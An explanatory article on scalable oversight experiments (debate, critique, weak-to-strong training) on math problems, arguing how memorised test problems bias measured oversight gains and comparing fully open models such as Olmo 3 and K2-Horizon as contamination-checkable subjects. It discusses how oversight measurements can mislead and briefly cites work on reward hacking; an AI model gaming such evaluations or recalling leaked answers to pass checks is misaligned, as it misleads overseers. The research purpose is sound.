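# Language models with fully open training data as contamination-checked subjects for oversight experiments

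## Oversight experiments on math problems, and what memorised answers do to them

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety that studies how to supervise an AI system that is better at a task than its supervisor. Developers train language models in large part by having people, or other models in their place, rate answers, and then making highly rated answers more likely. This depends on raters being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Many raters can't when the answers are long proofs or large programs, and training may then reward answers that only look right. Researchers have proposed several methods to help weak supervisors, and they test them in small experiments on current models, often with math problems.

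An oversight experiment has a *subject model*, which answers, argues or learns, and an *overseer*, a person or weaker model that judges, labels or rewards what the subject model produces. The experimenter keeps the correct answers from the overseer and uses them afterwards to count how often the overseer (or the model it trained) was right. The design simplifies an older one called sandwiching, in which non-experts work with a model whose ability lies between their own and that of experts. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) replaced the experts with a fixed answer key and the non-experts with weaker language models, which made it practical to run the experiment with about five million model calls.

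Many well-known math problems are on the web with their solutions, and language models learn from web text. If the overseer or the subject model saw a problem in training, its score may reflect recall, and the experiment then measures something other than oversight. Outsiders cannot check for this when the training data is private, as it is for closed models, which developers offer only as a service, and for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A fully open model comes with its weights, training code and training data, so researchers can search the data for the test problems before trusting a result, though releases differ in how complete the data is. The strongest models are closed, so researchers who want this check have to use less capable ones.

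### Debate, critique and weak-to-strong training

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a zero-sum game. Two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which of them gave the more true and useful information. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, so that a judge can follow an argument it could never have produced. In experiments the judge is often a weaker model. Kenton and colleagues gave it a question with two possible answers, had one debater argue for each, and compared the judge's accuracy with two other arrangements. In *consultancy* a single model argues for one answer, and in their main version that answer was wrong half the time. In direct question-answering the judge gets no help at all. The distance from an unaided judge is the *oversight gain*:

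oversight gain = overseer's accuracy with the method − overseer's accuracy without it

Papers use different baselines to measure how much debate helps a judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposes its own solution and another agrees or disagrees with it. The paper's nearest equivalent to an unaided judge sees the problem and the proposed answer but no further argument. Several debate papers instead report the gain over consultancy. That gain is easier to achieve because a consultant with an assigned side misleads the judge half the time by design.

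In critique, a model looks for flaws in an answer but doesn't compete against another model. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to point out flaws in summaries, and people who had access to those critiques found about 50% more flaws. The team also used artificial tasks such as adding two six-digit numbers, because a short program can check both the answer and the critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) extends the method to critiques of critiques, based on the hypothesis that criticising a critique is easier than criticising the original answer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a weak model only comment on a strong model's answer, which the strong model then revised. In their math test, Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from the Chinese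 company Alibaba, commented on the larger Qwen3-8B's answers to 60 competition problems. The larger model went from 43 correct answers (71.67%) to 45 (75.00%), and with so few problems, one or two leaked ones can change the finding.

Weak-to-strong training has the overseer teach. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set it up in three steps. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label fresh questions, mistakes included. They trained a large model on those flawed labels. Then they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. Call the three resulting test scores W (the weak supervisor), S (the student) and C (the ceiling). The *performance gap recovered* is

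PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

A value of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that it did as well as a model with a perfect teacher. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues recently built a math version, in which the models decide whether a proposed solution is correct. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat was the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base the student. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives three reasons for choosing that pair: a wide gap in ability, a supervisor that beats chance, and models small enough to train quickly. It does not list access to the training text as a reason.

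### Why mathematics, and which problems

Math is used mostly for practical reasons. A program can mark a problem with a single numerical answer, whereas expert labels for the errors in a long piece of reasoning are slow and expensive to produce, as *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out. Problems vary widely in difficulty, so an experimenter can pick a level at which the overseer struggles and the subject model mostly succeeds. The overseer can also see everything the subject model sees. Early debate experiments relied on reading comprehension with the text hidden from the judge, where a debate can help simply because the debaters quote the text. Kenton and colleagues wanted the gap between judge and debaters to come from ability as well as access to information, and math problems provide a gap in ability.

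A program that checks only the last line will pass a solution that reaches the right number by wrong steps. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), who ran their own tests on school math in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, warn that oversight methods may do well in these experiments only because math has correct answers to check against.

Four problem sets recur in these experiments. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems written for it by people, with 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one of the paper's three samples, Tina buys 36 sodas for a party of six, at which three people have 3 each, two have 4 each and one has 5. The printed solution says 11 sodas are left, but the right answer is 14,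 because the solution adds a stray 3 to the number drunk. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors. Such errors can help detect memorisation, since a model that answers "11" has more likely remembered the printed answer than worked it out.

MATH is a harder dataset of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. It has 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems, covering seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. One of the easier problems is to count the different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones (seven). A computer science doctoral student who did not much like mathematics solved about 40% of a sample, and a triple gold medallist of the International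 Mathematical Olympiad solved 90%. Every solution ends with a marked final answer in a fixed format, so a program can check it against the key. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention that many of the problems are available on a public website. The problems are therefore easy to collect, whether by someone building a dataset or by a web crawler.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) moved 4,500 of the 5,000 problems in the MATH test set into its training data and tested on the remaining 500, now known as MATH-500. Later work, such as *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), kept this split, with 12,000 problems for training. Those 12,000 legitimately include nine tenths of the original test set, so if a model trained on them is later given questions from the full test set, most of the questions will have been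 in its training data.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is an exam for strong high-school students, held since 1983. The Mathematical Association of America describes it as 15 questions in three hours, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer. There are two versions, AIME I and AIME II, so a typical year yields 30 problems. With a thousand possible answers, a lucky guess is unlikely, but such short answers are very easy for a model to memorise. Recent exams are useful to experimenters because a model whose training data ends before an exam takes place cannot have read it. Lightman and colleagues used the same reasoning when they checked their results on science and math exams released after they had compiled their pretraining data. Older AIME problems may have been in a model's training data, and some are in MATH.

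When Elasky and colleagues looked for tasks with checkable answers to test debate on, they found that most available benchmarks were either saturated, meaning that models already solve nearly every problem, or noisily labelled. They chose programming problems and grid puzzles. An experimenter who stays with math needs problems that are hard enough for a good model to get some wrong but are absent from its training data. This is difficult because people copy the famous hard problems, which makes them more likely to end up in that data.

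### How a test problem gets into training

Language models are trained in stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous, mostly unsorted body of text. *Midtraining* continues with a smaller, curated selection, often rich in mathematics, code and question-and-answer material. *Post-training* turns the result into an assistant. The developer first trains the model on examples of good responses (instruction tuning), then has it produce its own answers and reinforces those that earn a reward (reinforcement learning). Lightman and colleagues used an early version of the first steps. They started from a GPT-4 model trained only to predict text, trained it further on about 1.5 billion tokens of math-related material, and then trained it on solutions in a step-by-step format.

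Test problems can enter the training data at any of these points. A pretraining crawl may pick up a forum thread about a competition. A midtraining set may include a compilation of exercises with worked solutions, and reinforcement learning problems come with answers because the reward depends on them. A search of only the pretraining text therefore misses the midtraining and reinforcement learning data, where test problems are most likely to be.

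*Contamination* here means the presence of test problems, or close equivalents, in a model's training data. Some writers use the word more broadly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also counts exposure to "semantically related knowledge", and *WinoWhat* (2025) reports a scale of severity that runs from general information about a benchmark to the test items with their labels. The broader sense covers too much for oversight experiments, because a textbook page on completing the square is semantically related to dozens of MATH problems, and a model that learned the technique from it has learned mathematics. The concern is text from which a model could learn the answer to a particular test problem. Such text may be an *exact duplicate*, which repeats the problem word for word or nearly so, or a *semantic duplicate*, which has the same content in other words, notation or another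 language.

Contamination also does not always lead to memorisation. A model may be trained on a problem once among trillions of words and retain nothing of it, although *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that even a single copy of the MATH test set matters in small models. Burns and colleagues list "pretraining leakage" among the limits of their own method, but they use the term for a different problem. Their strong models had been trained on a great deal of text by people who were good at the task, so the ability may have been unusually easy to bring out, and deleting every copy of the test problems would not change that.

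### Who has memorised the answers

The bias depends on whether the overseer or the model it oversees has memorised the answers. *RTLC* (2026), which tests a way of prompting models that act as judges, or overseers, concedes that the training data of any current judge almost certainly contains MATH and the other datasets that supplied its test items. It also reports the test creators' argument that recalling an answer from the source dataset should not help the judge much, because the judge compares two responses written by another model. This is plausible for essays but looks weak for math, where a judge that remembers the answer "7" can pick the response that ends in 7.

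A constructed example gives the size of the effect. Suppose a judge is right on 60% of items alone and on 80% with the help of a debate, an oversight gain of 20 points. Now suppose it has memorised 30% of the items, always gets those right, and does as before on the rest. With A for its accuracy on items it has not memorised and m for the memorised share,

observed accuracy = m + (1 − m) × A

Alone it scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 72%. With help it scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 86%. The gain has shrunk to 14 points, and in general

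observed gain = (1 − m) × true gain

Debate works as well as it did before, but its measured gain is smaller because it cannot improve the 30% of items whose answers were memorised. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) makes the same argument about step-by-step reasoning: if a model had memorised the answers, answering directly would close part of the gap, since the model could reproduce an answer without deriving it. An experimenter who can identify the memorised items can drop them and recover the 20-point gain. An experimenter who cannot identify them has no way to detect the problem from the scores of 72 and 86.

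The formula assumes that the memorised items are as hard as the others, which they may not be. The gain stays at 20 points if the judge would have got all the memorised items right anyway, but falls to zero if they include every item on which the debate would have corrected the judge.

An overseer's private knowledge can also make a method look better than it is when the method is compared with the subject model as well as with the overseer working alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found signs of this with human overseers. They reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people who talked to a model outscored both the model and people without one. They suggest that part of this success may come from people answering when they know the answer and otherwise going along with the model. If the judge in the example did the same, and the subject model were right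 75% of the time on memorised and other items alike, the judge would score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 82.5% without weighing any arguments. That is higher than both the model's 75% and the judge's own 72%.

When only the subject model has memorised answers, the overseer has fewer mistakes to catch, and trusting the model scores better than it should. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe the extreme case, a judge that believes whatever answer the model freely chooses. They argue that because current models mostly choose the correct answer, this would outscore any real method with a weak judge, although it involves no oversight. Leaked problems bring an experiment closer to this case. If a fifth of the problems have leaked, a model that is right on 70% of the clean ones and all of the leaked ones scores 76%, and so does a judge that approves every answer.

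The effect of memorisation is harder to predict in debates with assigned sides. The honest debater can recite a polished solution, but its opponent can also recall which result it has to discredit, so the bias could go either way. If the judge has memorised the same problems as the debaters, it can answer them from memory, and the gain from debate shrinks as in the first example. This overlap is probably common, since models trained on similar web text tend to memorise the same widely copied problems.

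In weak-to-strong training a leak usually flatters the method. Take another constructed example, with scores in per cent on problems that have open-ended answers (so that 50 is well above chance). The weak supervisor scores 50, the student 62 and the ceiling model 80. The performance gap recovered is (62 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 0.40. Now let 20% of the test problems be in the large model's pretraining data, and suppose that the student and the ceiling model both get all of those right while the supervisor stays at 50. The student's score becomes 20 + 0.80 × 62 = 69.6 and the ceiling 20 + 0.80 × 80 = 84, so

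PGR = (69.6 − 50) / (84 − 50) = 19.6 / 34 ≈ 0.58

The student learned nothing extra from its supervisor. With L for the leaked share, the general formula is

observed PGR = [(1 − L)(S − W) + L(100 − W)] / [(1 − L)(C − W) + L(100 − W)]

The term L(100 − W), here 10 points, appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Adding the same positive amount to both parts of a fraction smaller than 1 moves it towards 1, and the increase is largest for the worst methods. A student that recovered nothing, and scored 50 like its supervisor, would have a measured recovery of 10 / 34, or 0.29, instead of 0.

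All this assumes that the student still gives the memorised answer after training on labels that are often wrong, which may not be true. If the flawed labels teach it to imitate its supervisor even on problems it has memorised, only the ceiling rises and the method looks worse than it is. If the supervisor has memorised the same problems, the effects cancel out.

| Who gets the leaked 20% right from memory | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
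|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 62 | 80 | 0.40 |
| Student and ceiling model | 50 | 69.6 | 84 | 0.58 |
| Ceiling model only | 50 | 62 | 84 | 0.35 |
| All three | 60 | 69.6 | 84 | 0.40 |

The same leak can thus raise the result, lower it or leave it unchanged, and readers cannot tell which from the three published scores. Wen and colleagues state that they made sure nobody could solve their datasets simply by memorising pretraining data. They may well be right, but readers cannot confirm it by searching the training text, because the models have open weights but no public training text.

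## Three views on which models to experiment on

An experimenter who wants to search a model's training text has to accept a less capable model, and researchers disagree about whether this is worthwhile. Some would use fully open models, so that anyone can check whether a problem was in the training data. Others would use the strongest models available and limit leakage by choosing new problems. There is also a case for using both kinds of model, or for planting test problems in the training data so that the experimenter knows which ones the model was trained on.

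Few people have written about which models to use for oversight experiments specifically. The arguments for open data come mostly from researchers who study contamination and training data, while the arguments for strong models come mostly from safety staff at AI companies and people who test debate. The two groups seldom respond to each other directly.

### Use fully open models

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied how much a model's test score rises after training on reworded copies of the test's problems. They chose the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), because they could check what it had already been trained on. Some developers let customers train a closed model further, but that model might already have been trained on the same problems or close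 variants of them. It would then gain little from the extra training, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that reworded copies do no harm. The same reasoning applies to a student model in weak-to-strong training.

Open data also lets outsiders catch what the developer missed. Ai2 tries to filter test problems out of its training data, yet Spiesberger and colleagues found that the data contained exact copies of about half the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic test that Ai2 used to evaluate OLMo 3. With a closed model, outsiders have only indirect evidence. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) note in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4 on programming problems from the contest site Codeforces, and reported no contamination. It later emerged that the model solved all ten problems in a set from before 2021 but none in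 a more recent set. That pattern suggests memorisation, but nobody outside OpenAI could check the training data to confirm it.

In Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs*, Marc Marone, a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University, says that a model with documented training "doesn't need to be the absolute best model". Marone's team wanted to estimate how recent a model's knowledge is, so they fed models dated versions of the same documents and measured how unexpected the text was to each model. With OLMo, they could check the results by looking up which versions were in the training data. They ran the same method on closed models but could not verify the results. Ai2 published Marone's remark to promote its own model, but being able to check results is a real advantage.

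Open releases can also include checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. Shubhra Mishra and colleagues used OLMo's checkpoints to study how models learn school mathematics, as Ai2's *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025) describes. They tested the checkpoints on questions tied to single skills, such as fractions or systems of equations. Knowing what was in the training data helped them form hypotheses about where the model's skills came from. Oversight experimenters could use earlier checkpoints as ready-made weaker overseers and later ones as stronger subject models, although all of them would share any leaks from early in training.

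Few such models have been available. Zhang and colleagues checked whether outsiders could assess *train-test overlap*, their term for the extent to which test data appears in the training data, for the flagship models of 30 developers as of September 2024. Outsiders could do so for nine models, four of which (Pythia, OLMo, RedPajama-INCITE and StarCoder 2) had public training data. For the other five, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, the developers had published an analysis of overlap or an account of their filtering, which readers had to take on trust. Zhang and colleagues ask developers to publish either the data or the overlap figures, but they don't tell experimenters which models to use. Experimenters who want more than the developer's word would need to use only fully open models.

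That count is now out of date, and the newer ones look worse. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose and found that none adequately reports overlap between training and test data, not even IBM, which scored 95 out of 100 overall. Three influential developers of open models averaged about 30, including Alibaba, whose Qwen models are used repeatedly in oversight experiments. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) examined 41 releases from 17 model families, in a search that closed in August 2026. None met the requirement on overlap, although 14 gave substantial access to training code and to data or the means of rebuilding it.

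Zhang and colleagues counted public data as enough, whereas Islam and Zaman required a report covering all the relevant evaluations and gave no credit for figures on a few selected ones. The fall from nine to zero therefore doesn't mean that outsiders can check fewer models than before. Islam and Zaman's count does show that experimenters who pick a fully open model will probably have to search its training data for contamination themselves. The documentation can also change from one release to the next. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 each met 17 of the 24 requirements in the audit, but three of the 17 were different.

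### Use the strongest models available

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a 2022 definition by Bowman and colleagues, in which oversight is meant for systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". If most people can check a model's answers unaided, an experiment on that model tests an easier problem.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes the fullest case for experimenting on frontier models. Anthropic argues that many of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, so researchers cannot make much progress on them without such systems. It also argues that some safety methods, such as debate, work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic adds, convincing evidence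 of it will probably have to come from large models. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan repeated much of this in a statement that US Senator Chuck Schumer's office published. Sam Bowman, first author of the 2022 definition, wrote in *The Checklist* (2024) that Anthropic's ability to do its safety work depends in large part on access to frontier technology.

These statements all come from people at a company that sells frontier models, and Anthropic acknowledges that research of this kind could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. Of the four reasons, the one about debate is the most relevant to math experiments, and it only sets a minimum level of ability. If debate needs a model of a certain ability, a fully open model above that level is enough, even if much better closed models exist.

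The results of Elasky and colleagues show why the minimum might matter. They tested debate on five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, and measured how well the judge told correct answers from incorrect ones using macro-F1, which weights both kinds of answer equally. On grid puzzles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the problems alone and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%, debate raised the judge's score by 14.0 points over consultancy. With Claude Opus 4.6 debating and Opus 4.5 judging, the gain was 15.7 points. On programming problems, debate helped one pair of Qwen models by 7.3 or 14.0 points, depending on the prompt, but made no significant difference for gpt-oss-120B with gpt-oss-20B (+1.4) or Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3-4B (−0.2).

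An experimenter who had only those last two pairs would have concluded that debate doesn't work. Elasky and colleagues describe the three pairs that benefited as the most capable, but warn that five pairs are few and that the puzzles were much harder than the programming problems, so it is hard to separate the models' ability from other differences. In their account, debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checks what the critic says. Two fully open models might meet both conditions.

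Strong models are also useful for projecting a trend. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that experiments can only use the models that exist. Their answer is to measure how the advantage of honesty changes as debaters become more persuasive. They define the *agent score difference* as

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after a model argues for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after a model argues for that instead. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29, so a debater is more likely to win by arguing for the truth. In a small test on 100 GSM8K questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 models as debaters, the difference tended to be larger for more persuasive debaters. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues take this as a sign,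 though not a guarantee, that debate will keep rewarding honesty as models improve.

A trend like this is more convincing when it extends to more capable models, which is a reason to experiment on strong ones. But GSM8K had been public for years by then, so the judge may have memorised some of the answers. Readers can't find out how many, because none of these models has public training data.

Supporters of strong models would reply that an experimenter can choose problems the model has not seen. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) limits its main analysis to 29 problems from 2025 competitions, a fifth of its dataset, because all three models tested did better on problems from before their training cutoffs (by 14.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro). It also asks developers to be more open about their training data, as the other camp does. New problems can still be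 contaminated, because versions of them may already have appeared in older contests or on forums, as *MathArena* (2025) points out. Zhang and colleagues add that each new generation of models trains on more recent text, so later models may have seen problems that were new to earlier ones.

Another possible defence of using closed models is that answers memorised by the judge usually shrink the measured gain from debate. An experimenter who sees a gain with a closed judge can therefore still say that debate helps, even if they don't know how large the gain really is, and that may be enough for an early test of a method. The defence fails for weak-to-strong training, where contamination tends to make the method look better than it is.

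A lot of safety research doesn't use the strongest models, which *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety* attributes to computing costs and convenience. It predicts that computing power could become the main constraint once AI systems run most experiments themselves, which might push researchers towards models even further behind the best. This is an argument for small models but not for fully open ones in particular, since a small open-weight model without public training data costs no more to run.

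### Use both, or plant the test problems

A researcher can plant test data in the training text instead of searching for leaks. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* trains dozens of models from scratch on text with different numbers of copies of a test set. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) fits many experiments into a single training run of an OLMo 2 model. One of them inserts test questions with their answers, some 4 times and others 12, 36 or 144 times, and leaves out 10,000 questions for comparison. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes using planted test data to correct for contamination.

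This works like a drug trial in which the researcher sets the dose. If the researcher assigns questions to groups at random, any copies already in the training data will be spread about evenly, and a difference in scores between the groups measures the effect of the planted copies. A search that misses some natural copies then does less harm. The groups still have to be alike. *Train Once, Answer All* reports an odd result in one comparison, which the researchers suspected came from systematic differences between the groups of questions rather than from contamination.

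Planting problems during pretraining requires paying for a pretraining run, which in practice limits the experiment to a small model. It is cheaper to add them in a later round of training, as Spiesberger and colleagues did with OLMo 3. These studies measure how much planted problems raise a model's own test score. For an oversight experiment, the experimenter would also have to use that model as judge, debater or student, and compare the oversight gain, or the performance gap recovered, on planted and unplanted problems.

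Some researchers use both kinds of model, though no one has set out the case for doing so at length. Marone's team tested their method on OLMo, where they could verify it, and also on closed models. Anthropic did something similar in its experiment with automated researchers, though with open-weight models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong Qwen model on a weak one's labels. Their best method recovered 97% of the performance gap on a set of chat tasks, against 23% for two human researchers. Anthropic then tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4, where it brought no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic thinks this may be because this early trial tested only one idea and used a simple scoring method. Its Fellows programme, which ran the study, uses open-weight models for all its projects, so the company that argued most strongly for frontier research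 also does some of its oversight work on small models.

Replacing the Qwen models with a fully open pair would add the check on leaks to such a design, but the results would still be hard to interpret. Suppose debate helps a fully open judge by 5 points and a closed judge by 15. The closed judge may be better at following arguments, or the debaters in its experiment may have memorised polished solutions. Comparing the two results can't distinguish these explanations. To do that, the experimenter would need problems that the closed model is very unlikely to have seen, or an estimate, made with planted problems, of how much a leak affects the results.

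### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions of fact.

The case for fully open models depends more than the others do on whether a search can show that a problem was absent from the training data. Finding a copy proves that the problem was there, but a search that finds nothing may have missed a translation or a paraphrase. Searching is also hard. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), which used OLMo 2, mentions in a footnote that testing OLMo 2's data directly for contamination was harder than expected, because most tools need an enormous index. Marone also describes analysing so much data as very hard. If searches miss most of the copies that matter, letting anyone check the data is much less useful than it sounds.

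*Does a leaked problem change the result?* If models seldom memorize a problem that appears once or twice in their training data, an experimenter who picks a less capable model so that its data can be checked will rarely benefit from the check. If a few copies are enough for a model to memorize the answer, many published oversight results on old math problems are in doubt. Small and large models may also differ in how easily they memorize problems.

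Whether an open model is capable enough for the method under test matters more here than how far the best fully open model trails the best closed one. The answer can change with every release, so a choice that was reasonable in 2024 may not be now.

Supporters of experimenting on strong models also rely on results transferring to stronger systems, because today's best models are not the systems that oversight is ultimately meant for. The UK AI Security Institute warns that current oversight techniques depend on properties of today's systems, such as reasoning in readable text, that may not last. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which trained models on math with a weaker model as the judge, acknowledges that this differs in important ways from people overseeing superhuman AI. It also offers a more hopeful reading, in which each generation of models judges the next,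 so no supervisor is far weaker than the model it judges. If developers end up working this way, an experiment with a modest capability gap between two fully open models would resemble the real task more closely than Anthropic's argument suggests.

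## What fully open models publish and how good they are at mathematics

In 2023, the main choice for experimenters who wanted to search a model's training text was Pythia, whose largest version does little better than guessing on a standard multiple-choice exam. By November 2026, K2-Horizon was also available, and its largest version scores more than 90% on a recent AIME. But developers mean different things by "fully open", and K2-Horizon's release omits the midtraining and post-training text, where test problems are most likely to appear.

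### Who has released what

In 2023, the research group EleutherAI released Pythia, a family of base models (models without post-training) with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained them all on the same text collection, the Pile, in the same order, and saved 154 checkpoints of each. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (2026), Pythia is one of the most widely used suites of its kind, and researchers have relied on its shared recipe and checkpoints to study how models memorise.

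*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 Pythia checkpoints, from the untrained model to step 143,000, and 42 Olmo 3 checkpoints from that model's three training stages. An oversight researcher could use such a series to find when a model starts giving the answer to a leaked problem, and then check whether the problem appeared in the training text just before that point.

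Ai2 has released three relevant model families. *OLMo 2* describes models of 7 and 13 billion parameters trained on up to 5 trillion tokens, and one of 32 billion trained on up to 6 trillion. Olmo 3 followed in November 2025, and a stronger update, Olmo 3.1, in December. Olmicro came out on 30 November 2026 as a modern replacement for Pythia. Its five base models are all small, and pretraining the smallest takes about a day on a single machine with eight GPUs.

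Comparable models have also come from Stanford (Marin), a group of Swiss public institutions (Apertus), and the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi (K2-Horizon). *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six models. The largest is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, in this case 23 billion of its 375 billion parameters.

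The table's scores for OLMo 2, Apertus and Olmo 3 come from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which evaluated all three models on the same tests. The K2 Team measured K2-Horizon on a later AIME and before post-training, so its scores are only roughly comparable with the others.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Data anyone can download | Checkpoints | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
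| Pythia (2023) | 70M to 12B | about 300B | The Pile, but only in a reduced version | 154 per model | Largest model near chance on MMLU, a general knowledge exam |
| OLMo 2 (2024–25) | 7B, 13B, 32B | up to 6T | All stages | Yes, including reinforcement learning for the 32B | 32B Instruct: MATH 49.2, AIME 2025 0.9 |
| Marin (2025) | 8B, 32B | about 12.7T and 6.4T | Data from along the training process | Yes | Base model weaker than Olmo 3's |
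| Apertus (2025) | 8B, 70B | 15T | Data from along the training process | Yes | 70B Instruct: MATH 36.2, AIME 2025 0.1 |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 7B, 32B | up to 5.9T, then 150B to 200B | All stages | All stages | 3.1 Think 32B: MATH 96.2, AIME 2025 78.1 |
| Olmicro (2026) | 275M to 2.7B | 0.6T to 5.3T | All three stages (no post-training) | 1,707 in total | 2.7B: average of 56.5 on a suite that includes math |
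| K2-Horizon (2026) | 0.9B to 375B | 5T to 22T, then up to 1.9T | 21.6 TB of pretraining data | 380 in total | 375B after midtraining: GSM8K 95.1, AIME 2026 92.5 |

### How complete the data is

Olmo 3's release is the most useful for finding leaked problems. Ettinger and colleagues publish the data for pretraining, midtraining and a further stage on long documents, as well as the examples, preference pairs and reinforcement learning problems from post-training. For the stages before post-training, they publish the *pool*, which is all the cleaned text they could have used, and the *mix*, which is the tokens the model trained on. The pretraining pool holds 9 trillion tokens and the mix about 6 trillion.

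The difference matters because the model may never have trained on a problem in the pool. It may also have trained on the same problem several times, since Ai2 repeats some of the better text in the mix. Only a count in the mix shows how many copies the model trained on.

Complete training data can also reveal that a model has trained on the problems an experimenter wants to use. Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* reports that the OLMo 2 models went through reinforcement learning on prompts from GSM8K and MATH. An experimenter who took problems from that training data would be testing the model on questions it had been rewarded for answering. An experimenter who knows this can choose other problems or use a checkpoint from before the reinforcement learning.

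The K2 Team released K2-Horizon's 21.6 terabytes of pretraining data as five datasets, including 4.46 terabytes of mathematics. The team built the mathematics data from about 250 million distinct problems, with solutions written by two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. A contest problem would most likely appear in this part, so it is very helpful that anyone can download it. The K2 Team did not check the solutions against reference answers, so a leaked problem may come with a wrong answer, and a model that memorised that answer would do worse on the test.

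The K2 Team also does not redistribute the pretraining datasets it took from other publishers, such as NVIDIA's filtered web text and a large collection of source code. By the team's count, these come to about 9.4 trillion tokens of prepared text. The download also lacks the team's multilingual text, about 1.9 trillion tokens in 17 languages.

An outsider can get many of the missing datasets from their original publishers. The K2 Team filtered some of them before training, but this does little harm to a search for leaks. Filtering only removes text, so a problem absent from the unfiltered dataset is also absent from the filtered one. The Arabic text is harder to reassemble because it comes from a corpus that developers compiled for Jais, another family of models.

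The larger gap is in the later stages, where the K2 Team released the programs that produced the midtraining and post-training data but not the data itself. These programs used other language models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to write tasks and solutions, often from documents found by web search. Running them again would produce similar data but not the same text, because the models' output varies from run to run and the web changes. Searching the regenerated data could give an idea of how common leaked problems were, but it couldn't show that a particular problem was absent from K2-Horizon's training data.

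An experimenter could avoid the problem by using a checkpoint from the end of pretraining, before K2-Horizon was trained on any of the unpublished later data. That checkpoint would be somewhat less capable. The largest model's score on AIME 2026 rose from 81.3% after the first of four midtraining stages to 92.5% after the last. The experimenter would also have to do the instruction tuning, using their own checked data.

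Nemotron, from the chip company NVIDIA, is partly open. NVIDIA publishes the weights and a good deal of training data, including web text, mathematics, code and post-training examples, and K2-Horizon's developers relied heavily on these datasets. The K2 Team nevertheless lists the largest version, Nemotron 3 Ultra, as an open-weight model. For an oversight experiment, searching the published datasets can reveal a leaked problem but can't rule one out unless they include all the model's training data. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters and scored a little below K2-Horizon's largest model on all three science tests in the K2 Team's comparison, so an experimenter would lose little ability by choosing K2-Horizon instead.

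### Whether the Pile is still available

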